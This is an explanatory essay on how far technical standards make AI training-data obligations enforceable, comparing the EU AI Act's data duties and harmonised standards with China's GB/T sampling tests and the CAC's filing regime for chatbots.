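# How effective are technical standards at making AI training data obligations enforceable?

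## Training data duties, technical standards and what makes a duty enforceable

Developers use training data to set the internal numbers, or parameters, of an AI model. Laws in the European Union, China and several American states now regulate what the data may contain, how good it must be, where developers may get it and what they must disclose about it. These laws mostly use general terms, such as requiring data to be "representative" or a public summary to be "sufficiently detailed". Technical standards, which experts agree in recognised bodies, are supposed to turn such terms into requirements that an auditor, a regulator or a judge can check. Whether they do so for training data depends at least as much on the surrounding law as on the standards themselves.

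Developers usually train large language models in two stages. In pre-training, they run the model over a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust its parameters until it predicts well how a passage continues. Fine-tuning then uses a far smaller set of data with a particular purpose, such as sample answers by human writers or a hospital's discharge letters. Simpler systems, such as a program that scores loan applications, often learn from a single table of past cases. All of this counts as training data under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 3 defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters", in the text given by Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

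The two stages matter legally because different companies often carry them out. A bank that fine-tunes another company's language model has never seen the pre-training corpus. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for automating compliance checks under the AI Act, assigns each company responsibility for the data it controls. Under its approach, the bank must document its own fine-tuning data and the documents its system looks up, while the developer of the underlying model is responsible for the rest.

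### Kinds of training data duty

Content duties restrict what the data may contain. China has the most direct version, with a national standard that sets out how developers should test a corpus for illegal material. Europe's nearest equivalent applies to AI systems rather than directly to their training data. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned providers from marketing systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless reasonable safeguards are in place. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists data cleaning as a possible safeguard, but providers can rely on others, so this is at most a partial content duty.

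Duties of quality and representativeness concern how well the data fits its use. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (systems in listed uses such as hiring or credit scoring) to use data that is relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and gaps as possible. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, overlaps with this wherever the records describe people. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of practitioners' problems with data quality rules, compares the two laws and notes that the GDPR already obliges companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date, and to correct or erase what is wrong.

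Duties about the lawful origin of data cover both copyright and privacy. Developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting rights holders who have reserved their works from text and data mining. Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to collect or use personal data.

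Documentation and disclosure duties require developers to describe their training data but not to change it. Article 53 of the AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using a European Commission template. Security duties protect the data from tampering. Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training set to change how the system behaves.

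Some of these duties are easier to police than others. Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a summary, but outsiders cannot tell whether it collected several billion web pages lawfully unless it kept records of the collection and hands them over.

### What a technical standard is

EU Regulation 1025/2012 on standardisation defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The recognised bodies include the international organisations ISO and IEC, national institutes, and three European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they apply through their national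 standards bodies, which also vote on the final text.

Technical standards follow strict drafting conventions that auditors depend on. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company can therefore conform to a standard without following any of its recommendations. Each clause is also either normative, meaning it counts towards conformity, or informative, meaning it only explains.

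Technical standards resemble several other kinds of document. HZN, the Croatian standards institute, uses "normative document" in *Concepts, terms, definitions* as the umbrella term for standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations, since all of them give rules for some activity. They differ in who writes them and what happens if a company ignores them. A legislature writes a law, which binds everyone within its scope. A regulator issues guidance to explain how it reads the law. According to a lawyer in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI*, Britain relies heavily on this approach for AI, with separate regulators for data, communications and competition each issuing principles for their own field. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies sign.

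Some documents from standards committees cannot be used to fail anyone in an audit. For example, JTC 21's first overview of data questions, CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), is a 64-page technical report that collects definitions and maps the relevant laws and standards.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A technical standard is not binding in itself, and the most direct way to make it binding is to pass a law requiring compliance. The US Congress did this in 2008 for ASTM F963, a toy safety standard that had been voluntary.

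European legislators prefer a looser link between standards and legal duties. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws since 1985 have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity: authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise. Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, limits the presumption "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Following a standard that covers only record-keeping therefore creates no presumption that a company meets the requirement for representative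 data. A company may also prove compliance without following the standard, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) stresses that those who do follow it remain responsible for meeting the law itself. European courts have addressed at length how such presumptions fare in litigation.

The Commission presents its code of practice for general-purpose models as comparable to a harmonised standard. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, points out that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

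Licensing can have a stronger effect than either, without changing the standard's formal status. If an authority must approve a service before launch and its officials use a voluntary standard as their checklist, applicants will follow the standard. China applies recommended standards to public chatbots this way, through a procedure it calls filing.

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it followed a named standard or framework. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A company whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST, can raise that as a defence when customers sue. A company that ignores the framework commits no offence by doing so, but it cannot use this defence.

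Private parties can also make a standard binding by contract. Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies impose their data security standard on shops through the shops' contracts with banks, and a shop that doesn't comply risks penalties or losing the ability to take card payments. Only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a contract protects the buyer of an AI system far better than it protects the people whose data was used to train the system.

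Finally, a judge may treat a standard as persuasive but not binding evidence of due care, the level of caution that negligence law expects. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires.

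### Four conditions and one hiring tool

A training data duty is enforceable when it binds the company, it is precise enough for two competent checkers to reach the same verdict, the checkers can get the evidence, and failure has consequences. *MARLA* (2026), a framework for learning from compliance work under the AI Act, describes much the same process from the company's side, in which each obligation has to become a test specification or a procedure that somebody then has to carry out, document and report.

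A fictional company sells a tool that ranks applicants for shop jobs in Spain. It trained the tool on 200,000 past applications, and the law requires that data to be representative.

The AI Act lists employment as a high-risk use, but this year's amendments postponed the rules for listed uses until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Until then, training an employment system on an unbalanced dataset does not breach Article 10, although discrimination and data protection law already apply.

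"Representative" then has to be expressed as a number. One way is to compare each group's share of the training data, *p*, with its share of the people the company intends to use the tool on, *q*, and require *p*/*q* to be at least 0.8 for every combination of sex and age band. Suppose women over 50 make up 15 per cent of applicants for shop jobs in Spain but only 6 per cent of the training records (12,000 of 200,000). The ratio is 0.4, so the dataset fails. The company could fix this by adding about 13,600 applications from women over 50, which would raise their share to 12 per cent.

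The result depends on which population the company uses to set *q*, and the test does not specify one. If the company takes *q* from past applicants at its own client firms, only 7 per cent of whom were women over 50, the ratio becomes 0.86 and the same data passes. Article 10 refers to the persons on whom the system is intended to be used, which favours the wider population, but it gives no source for the figure and no tolerance. A standard could set both. Without one, each provider chooses its own, and the results become hard to compare between companies and countries, a problem *MARLA* warns of with ad hoc methods generally.

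Useful evidence would include a record of the dataset version, the counts by group, the source of the 15 per cent, the code that did the counting and the name of whoever signed it off. The Act supports much of this. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market and supply it when an authority makes a reasoned request. Article 74 also gives market surveillance authorities, the national inspectors of products on sale, access to the datasets. That access matters a lot because the makers of hiring tools perform their own conformity assessment, the formal check before launch, while an outside body does it for some other products.

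Checking is even harder if the group in question is an ethnic minority, because ethnicity is a specially protected category of personal data. The Act lets providers use such data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. An inspector who arrives two years later may therefore find only the company's table of results, with no way to check the count.

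The last condition is that a breach has consequences. A provider that has reason to think its system does not conform must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and fines for breaching the requirements run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### Standards for the data and standards for the process

The 0.8 rule is a standard for the data because it sets a property that the dataset must have. Many standards instead govern the process, which CEN-CENELEC's report defines as activities that turn inputs into outputs. A process standard for the hiring tool would require the company to identify the people the tool will be used on, compare the training data with them, record any gap and have a responsible manager decide what to do about it.

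Article 10 of the AI Act contains both process duties and duties about the data itself. Its second paragraph lists practices, such as recording where data came from and examining it for bias, and its third lists properties the datasets must have. The first harmonised standard for the Act, which appeared in October 2026, covers the provider's quality management system, so it concerns process.

An auditor checking a process reads procedures, interviews staff and follows a few decisions through the files, but may never open the dataset. Suppose the Spanish company measured the 0.4 and recorded it, and a manager accepted the gap because older applicants' records were hard to buy. This auditor would find conformity because the company followed its procedure. An auditor applying the data standard would count the records and fail the dataset.

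There is nevertheless a good argument for process standards. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set performance thresholds suitable for every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and records, and that separate profiles for sectors such as health, transport and banking set the thresholds. Some data standards, such as ISO/IEC 5259-2, part of an international series on data quality for machine learning, already provide measures for a dataset without setting a passing score.

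Until somebody writes the profiles, each company sets its own pass mark. *Governance-as-Code* treats this as an advantage and has each organisation declare a threshold for every vague legal term, so that software can test against it automatically. An auditor can check a declared threshold, but the Spanish company's dataset would have passed if the company had declared 0.3 instead of 0.8.

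## China's tests for training data

Unlike the Spanish hiring company, which could choose its own pass mark for its data, developers of public chatbots in China find most of theirs in two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), covers a whole chatbot service, from its training data to its complaints line. GB/T 45652, the same agency's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers only the data, in more detail. TC260, China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, drafted both. The T in their numbers marks them as recommended, and they have practical force because of the filing procedure for public chatbots. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs,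 companies needed more detailed guidance on how to apply China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which were broad.

Both standards mainly target what they call illegal and unhealthy information, meaning content that shows any of 29 risks listed in an appendix to GB/T 45654. Eight of these concern politics and public order, including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The remaining twelve cover commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property, and violations of personal rights, such as privacy and reputation.

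### Checking where the data came from

An assessor starts with the sources of the training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) defines a source as "a domain name, a data provider, an open-source training dataset, or the like", in the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before collecting from a source, the provider must randomly sample it, and must not collect from it if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or unhealthy. After collecting, the provider must sample the data it gathered and discard any source that exceeds the same limit.

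Under the evaluation method in GB/T 45654, the assessor checks the provider's records rather than repeating either exercise. The assessor draws at least a tenth of the records, reads the share of bad content in each, and confirms that the provider rejected every source above 5 per cent. The standard sets no minimum sample size, so the provider chooses its own, and a small sample can let a bad source through. If a tenth of a website's pages are bad, a provider that samples 20 pages will find no more than one bad page, and so accept the site, about 39 per cent of the time. If it samples 1,000 pages, it will almost never accept the site.

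What counts as a single source also affects the result. A provider that crawls a thousand websites itself has to reject any site where a fifth of the pages are bad. If it downloads the same sites as one open dataset, it can treat the dataset as a single source, and the bad site's pages are averaged with all the others. GB/T 45654 prevents this for datasets that consist of links, because it counts whatever the provider fetches through those links as data the provider collected itself.

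The rest of the source check is paperwork, which depends on how the provider obtained the data. For open-source datasets, the provider must comply with the licence or hold an authorisation, and the assessor checks a tenth of the datasets. For bought data, it needs a valid contract, the seller's assurances about origin, quality and safety, and documents that support them. If the seller cannot supply the assurances and documents, the provider may not use the data. To train on its users' conversations, it needs a record of their permission and must let them opt out through a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. For data it collects itself, it needs records of when and where it got each item.

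GB/T 45652 requires each sample to carry metadata on its origin. For a web page this is the URL, for a sample from another organisation's dataset it is the names of the dataset and the organisation, and for user data it is the service and the user. The assessor draws at least 1,000 samples for each kind of source, and all of them must have the right metadata. A provider that lost the URL for one sample in a thousand would therefore pass only about 37 per cent of the time. The metadata requirement is arguably the most useful evidence rule in either standard, because somebody with a URL can look up the page, ask its owner about permission and compare it with the provider's filtering logs.

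### How much bad content can pass

After the source checks, GB/T 45654 requires the provider to filter all its training data and remove illegal and unhealthy information. The compliance test is less strict than this duty. For each type of data (text, images, audio and video), people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software such as keyword lists and classifiers then checks at least 10 per cent of the data of each type, and at least 98 per cent must be clean. Failing either check means non-compliance.

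A 96 per cent mark on 4,000 items allows 160 bad ones. If the true share of bad items in the corpus is *p*, the chance of passing is the chance that a random sample contains 160 or fewer:

P(pass) = Σ C(4000, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(4000 − *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to 160.

Some other checks allow no failures, and for those the formula simplifies to (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *n* is the sample size. The table gives the results for the hand check and two of the zero-failure checks.

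| True share of bad items | Hand check of content: at most 160 in 4,000 | Personal information: none in 4,000 | Data that owners put off limits: none in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | almost always passes | 67% | 99% |
| 0.1% | almost always passes | 2% | 90% |
| 1% | almost always passes | almost never passes | 37% |
| 3% | almost always passes | almost never passes | 5% |
| 4% | 52% | almost never passes | 2% |
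| 5% | 0.2% | almost never passes | 0.6% |

The hand check distinguishes a corpus with 3 per cent bad material from one with 5 per cent almost perfectly, whatever the size of the corpus, because the precision of a random sample depends on the number of items drawn and hardly at all on the size of the whole. However, a provider with ten billion web pages could keep nearly 400 million bad ones, just under 4 per cent, and still have a better than even chance of passing.

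A provider that assesses itself can also repeat the test, because neither standard limits how many times it can draw a sample or requires it to report failed attempts. Data that is 4.5 per cent bad passes about 7 per cent of the time on a single draw, but a provider that draws ten fresh samples and keeps the best result has about an even chance of passing.

In the software check, by contrast, chance plays almost no part, because a tenth of a large corpus may be hundreds of millions of items. The result depends on the detector. If the detector catches a share *s* of the bad items and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, it flags *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*) of the data, and the provider passes if this is no more than 2 per cent. A corpus that is 3 per cent bad would pass with a weak detector that catches 60 per cent of the bad items and flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones, because the flagged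 share is 1.9 per cent. A corpus that is only 1 per cent bad would fail with a detector that catches 95 per cent of the bad items but also flags 1.5 per cent of the good ones, because the flagged share is 2.4 per cent.

Under GB/T 45654, a keyword list should contain at least 10,000 terms, including at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and should be updated weekly. But the standard sets no error rate for classifiers, and it does not require providers to check their data with a different classifier from the one they used for filtering. A provider that has removed everything its classifier flagged can run the same classifier again, and the data will score 100 per cent. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the 4,000 items that people read.

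The two standards also sample those items differently. GB/T 45652 draws 4,000 from all the data together, whereas GB/T 45654 requires images to pass on their own. If a tenth of the items in a corpus are images and the rest are texts, and 15 per cent of the images and 2 per cent of the texts are bad, then 3.3 per cent of all items are bad. The corpus would pass the hand check in GB/T 45652 more than 99 per cent of the time, but its images would fail under GB/T 45654.

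Two of GB/T 45652's own checks are also oddly mismatched. The manual check at the point of use allows up to 4 per cent of samples to be bad. An earlier check on the filtering stage takes at least 1,000 processed samples and requires each one either to be clean or to appear in the provider's records as a bad item kept out of training. A bad item that the filter missed has no such record, so a single one in the sample fails the check. If 1 per cent of the data were such items, the chance of a sample of 1,000 containing none would be about one in 23,000. Read literally, the filtering check makes the 4 per cent allowance almost irrelevant, so an assessor who wants to pass a provider has to read it loosely.

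### Checks that allow no failures

Both standards require a provider to have the consent of the people concerned, or another legal ground, before it trains on personal information. Sensitive information requires separate consent or another legal ground. Under GB/T 45654, the assessor first samples at least 1,000 items, or 10 per cent, from the data the provider has identified as personal. The assessor then samples at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus, which can catch personal information the provider missed, and does the same for sensitive information. If any item lacks a legal ground, the result is non-compliance.

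The test is very demanding. If one item in a thousand is unlawful, the provider passes about 2 per cent of the time, and to have even odds it must reduce the unlawful share to about one item in 5,800. Web pages name people far more often than that, so passing depends almost entirely on whether a legal ground other than consent covers them. The English translation is misleading here because it requires consent "and" compliance with other legal circumstances, where the Chinese text has 或者, meaning "or". Under the English wording, nobody could lawfully train on the open web. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to process, within reasonable limits, information that people have made public themselves. How strictly an assessor interprets "reasonable" will determine whether most web text passes or nearly every large corpus fails.

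Providers also may not collect data that others have clearly put off limits, for example through a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may fetch from a website. To test this, the assessor takes at least 1,000 items that the provider collected itself, confirms that each has a collection record, and then checks 100 of them to see whether any was off limits. A provider would still pass 37 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of the data it collected itself broke the rule, which would be ten million pages in a collection of a billion.

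The sample may be small because the check is laborious. The assessor has to know what the website's file said on the day of collection, perhaps two years earlier. The provider's record gives a time and an origin, but neither standard requires the provider to keep a copy of the file. Without a copy, the assessor must rely on an outside web archive or on the provider's word.

GB/T 45654 has a weaker test for copyright. The provider may not infringe others' intellectual property, but the assessor checks this by reading the provider's policy, interviewing the person in charge of it, looking for a complaints channel and typing test questions into the chatbot. None of these steps involves looking at the training data. GB/T 45652 adds a sample of at least 1,000 processed items, which must be free of major infringement risks unless the provider has dealt with them lawfully. But it gives no method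 for recognising infringement, and a page rarely shows who owns its text or whether the owner licensed it.

Privacy and copyright are also among the 29 risks, so the same page can count under two rules with different tolerances. A page that violates someone's privacy counts as one of the 160 failures allowed in the hand check, and can also make the whole corpus fail the personal information check. If assessors counted every copyrighted page without a licence as an infringement, hardly any web corpus could meet the 5 per cent limit. They presumably count only obvious cases, such as pirated books, but the text contains no such instruction.

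### Terms that assessors could read differently

All the sampling rules count items, but neither standard defines an item. The Chinese word, 条, can mean a document, a paragraph or a single line in a file. Suppose each document in a corpus has ten paragraphs, and 1 per cent of all the paragraphs, scattered at random, are bad. If an item is a paragraph, 1 per cent of the items are bad and the corpus passes easily. If an item is a document, 9.6 per cent of the items contain something bad, and the corpus fails both the hand check and the 5 per cent source limit. A provider can therefore improve its score by cutting documents into short pieces before sampling, even if it removes none of the bad content.

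The list of risks also leaves room for disagreement. Some entries, such as pornography, are fairly clear, but others are vaguer, including "false and harmful information", harm to the national image, and catch-all entries for other discrimination and other commercial violations. With 4,000 items, the sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way, so differences in assessors' judgement can easily outweigh it. If a lenient assessor marks 3 per cent of the items as bad and a strict one marks 5 per cent of the same items, they will reach opposite verdicts. GB/T 45654 defines its pass rate only for the chatbot's outputs, where it counts 31 risks. The two extra risks cover seriously inaccurate or unhelpful content in fields such as medicine and finance. The standard does not specify whether those two count against training data.

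The rule on foreign data sets no numerical limit. A provider that uses data from outside mainland China, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The assessor checks the usage records and decides whether the proportion within each batch of training data is reasonable. One assessor might accept a corpus that is 80 per cent foreign because so much of the web's text is in English, while another might want half. Neither standard defines a batch, which could mean a delivery of data, a stage of training or, in machine learning, the small set of examples a model processes between parameter updates. The rule is about as hard to check as Europe's requirement that data be "sufficiently representative".

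GB/T 45652 sets a numerical threshold for the variety of sources, but it may be worse than none. Data of the same type must come from several sources, each supplying at least 1 per cent of it. Code, images, audio, video and text in a given language each count as one type. The rule is presumably meant to stop providers from claiming variety by adding a tiny second source to a huge one. But if a source is a domain name, as in GB/T 45654, no type of data could have more than 100 sources. Web corpora for pre-training draw on millions of domains, so every developer that trains on the open web would break the rule.

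The test for the rule is worded more loosely than the requirement. It refers to each *kind* of source, giving websites, other organisations or individuals, and users as examples, and it applies to open-source datasets. On that reading, a provider needs at least two kinds of source, each supplying 1 per cent or more of the data, which is easy to satisfy. This would still produce strange results. A provider with 99.5 per cent web text and 0.5 per cent user conversations would fail, but could fix the problem by deleting the conversations and adding a purchased collection of news articles. An official could use the requirement's stricter wording to reject almost any provider, and the provider could cite the test's looser wording in its defence.

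### Fine-tuning and annotation data

GB/T 45652 also applies the collection and filtering rules to fine-tuning data and adds further requirements. If another generative AI service generated the data, the provider must record the supplier, the version and the time. That record would show whether the provider trained its model on a competitor's answers. A provider that fine-tunes in several rounds must record and publish when each version changed and what changed. The evaluation method checks only whether the provider recorded this information, so a provider that recorded it but published nothing would pass.

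A third standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674, 2025), covers annotation, the work of writing sample answers to prompts or ranking a model's answers. Counting rules work better here because each item is a prompt with its response, which is easy to identify. The standard separates functional annotation, which trains the model to do a task, from safety annotation, which trains it to handle risky requests. The same person may not both write and review an annotation. A reviewer must approve every safety item, and if more than 5 per cent of the safety items in a batch fail the check, the organiser must discard the whole batch.

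The standard also recommends that safety items make up at least 3 per cent of all annotated data, with at least 200 items for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. The 3 per cent minimum exceeds that total only in sets of more than about 207,000 annotations.

### From TC260-003 to the final texts

The tests for training data began as firm requirements. TC260's technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, February 2024) set the 96 and 98 per cent marks in its main text, with the word "shall". Providers could assess themselves or hire an outside body. If they assessed themselves, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part all had to sign the report. A provider that missed a requirement could explain why, and either show that its own method achieved the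 same safety or describe how it planned to comply.

TC260 then rewrote the document as a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a draft released for comment that May, kept the 5 per cent limit on each source but moved the 96 and 98 per cent marks to an appendix headed "for reference". The draft also dropped the signatures and a ban on training with information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Read literally, that ban had excluded foreign websites that Chinese internet users cannot reach, even if their content was harmless.

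The final GB/T 45654 has the same arrangement. Its Appendix B contains every sample size, including the 4,000 items for the hand check and the 100 for off-limits data, but the appendix is only informative. The main text contains the provider's duties, which are the 5 per cent limit, the filtering of all data, the records and the consent. The committee did move one pass mark back into the main text as a "shall" requirement, under which at least 90 per cent of a sample of the chatbot's outputs must be free of the 31 risks. The pass marks for training data stayed in the appendix, which suggests that the drafters cared more about a chatbot's outputs than about its training data.

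The copyright rules also became weaker. TC260-003 and the May 2024 draft both required providers to check for the main infringement risks before training and recommended publishing a summary of the parts of the training data that involve intellectual property. The final GB/T 45654 contains neither provision. GB/T 45652 includes the check before training, but neither standard includes the public summary. Rights holders therefore lost the only provision that would have let them learn, without a complaint or a lawsuit, what a developer had used.

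GB/T 45652 grew stricter over the same period. Its April 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), had no 5 per cent limit or 1 per cent rule, and its metadata checks used 100 samples, where the final text uses 1,000. If 1 per cent of its samples lacked a proper record of origin, a provider would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the draft's test but almost no chance of passing the final one.

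The final GB/T 45652 also kept its evaluation methods in the body, as clause 7, which repeats the 96 and 98 per cent thresholds. A provider that claims conformity with the standard can't dismiss these methods as reference material, because they are in the body and each group of tests ends with a rule for deciding conformity. Some doubt remains because the standard's opening clause distinguishes the requirements it specifies from the evaluation methods it "describes". A provider that failed the sampling test but could show that it had filtered all its data might argue that it had still met the requirement.

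### Who wrote the tests and who could read them

Companies that have to pass these tests helped to write them. The preface to GB/T 45654 lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, iFlytek, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI among its drafting organisations, along with the government's computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several universities. Most of these companies also helped to draft GB/T 45652, though its list doesn't include DeepSeek or MiniMax. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards work for European standards bodies, reported that at a session in April 2024 TC260 invited more of the industry to take part in trials of the drafts.

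Company participation is normal in standards work, and useful because people who run training pipelines know which checks are possible. It also gives the regulated firms a say over their own pass marks. It is hard to tell whether they used it to weaken the tests. The prefaces do not record who proposed what, and revisions to the drafts made the marks for training data advisory in one standard but added new limits to the other. A chatbot developer seems unlikely to have asked for the 1 per cent rule.

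The public had to wait for the texts of the three standards. The two agencies that issue national standards approved all three on 25 April 2025, and MLex's *China introduces three national standards for generative AI services* (2025) reported them on 23 May. MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, hosts copies time-stamped 14 to 22 May, so finished files existed by then. TC260 put the full text of GB/T 45654 on its website on 30 June, four months before it took effect. The other two texts took much longer to appear. CSET (2025) described the delays as a step backwards in transparency and doubted how far Chinese companies would heed the standards while racing to release new models, though it offered no data on compliance.

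The delay in publication affects enforcement as well as openness. Officials and the companies on the drafting committees presumably had the texts all along, but smaller developers could not prepare for tests they had not seen, and journalists and rights holders could not hold companies to them. As of 19 December 2025, seven weeks after the standards on training data and annotation took effect, CSET had not seen a public copy of the full text of either.

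## How Chinese regulators and courts use the standards

GB/T 45654 is only a recommended standard, so a Chinese developer does not break the law merely because its training data fails the standard's sampling tests. However, under China's Standardisation Law, a company that publicly declares that it follows such a standard is civilly liable if its product or service falls short. The legal duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The standards matter to the extent that officials and judges rely on them when applying the Interim Measures and other laws.

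### What the Interim Measures require

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, to avoid infringing other people's intellectual property, and to have consent or another legal ground to train on personal information. They must take effective measures to improve the quality of the data and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 adds rules for annotation, including clear instructions for annotators and sample checks of their work. Article 7 contains no numbers and names no standard, so on its own it is about as hard to apply as Article 10 of the EU's AI Act.

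The stricter draft of April 2023 would have required providers to guarantee that their data was truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, whereas the final text requires only effective measures. The agencies also dropped a proposed fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Under the final Article 21, officials punish violations under other laws where those laws provide a penalty. Otherwise, they can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service only if the company refuses or the case is serious.

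The possible penalty depends heavily on which part of Article 7 a developer has breached. Training on personal information without a legal ground also violates the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. A developer whose data is merely inaccurate or one-sided would probably get a warning first.

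On paper, officials have good access to evidence. Under Article 19, a provider under inspection must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and its algorithms, and must give the inspectors technical and data support. Rights holders and the people described in the data get no such access.

### How filing works

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a safety assessment and a filing from providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Officials read this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that use a model only internally.

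The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026) describes two routes for generative AI services. A provider with its own model applies through its local internet regulator and completes the filing with the national CAC. An app that calls a filed model through an API only needs to register with the local regulator. Registration has little to do with training data, because the developer of the underlying model trained it and should already have filed.

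Applicants for filing submit a form, their safety assessment report, the service agreement, the annotation rules, the list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the material and tests the service, then passes the application to the CAC in Beijing for a second review. In its 2024 technical document, the forerunner of GB/T 45654, TC260 told providers to assess themselves against the document and submit the report when they filed. This is mainly how a voluntary text became a condition of launching a chatbot.

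*China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) describes the reviews. According to people involved, officials asked each model large numbers of questions, many of them politically sensitive, and also reviewed its training data and safety procedures. An employee of one AI company said the company failed the first time without being given a clear reason, consulted other companies about what to change, and passed on the second attempt after months of work. This account predates the final standards, but it suggests that applicants had to satisfy the officials' judgement as well as pass the written tests.

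Officials could repeat some of the tests. Rereading the 4,000 text samples for each of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 would mean checking 532,000 items. At a minute each, that is about 8,900 hours, or two months' work for around 28 people. This would be a modest workload for a national regulator, but someone other than the developer would have to draw the samples from the full corpus, because a developer could choose clean ones. The CAC's notices do not show whether officials repeat the tests or rely on the developer's report.

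### The public record of filings

About every two months, the CAC publishes a notice listing the services that have completed filing. The pace of filings has risen sharply this year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) describes the registry at the end of last year, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers the first notices of 2026, including the one for March and April. The business news service Yicai reported the next two in *988 Generative AI Services Filed by 30 June* (2026) and *124 New Generative AI Services Filed in July and August* (2026). The CAC published the latest notice on 20 November.

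| Period | New filings | Total filed | New app registrations | Total apps registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

Foreign companies have also filed. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services running on mobile phones had completed the filing procedure. They included Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, according to *AI Monthly* (2026) from the law firm Merits & Tree.

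None of these notices lists a refusal. Each total equals the previous total plus the new filings, so the CAC either revoked no filings in this period or did not subtract those it revoked. Without the number of applications, outsiders cannot calculate what share fail, or how many fail because of their training data. The rise from 48 filings to 133 could mean that more companies are meeting the tests, more are applying, or the review has become easier.

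Because the CAC does not publish its reasons for refusals, the vaguer parts of the standards also remain unsettled. For example, GB/T 45654 requires a "reasonable" mix of Chinese and foreign data. If the CAC published even anonymous summaries of refusals, developers could learn roughly what proportion officials accept. Instead, they learn this from their local office or from competitors.

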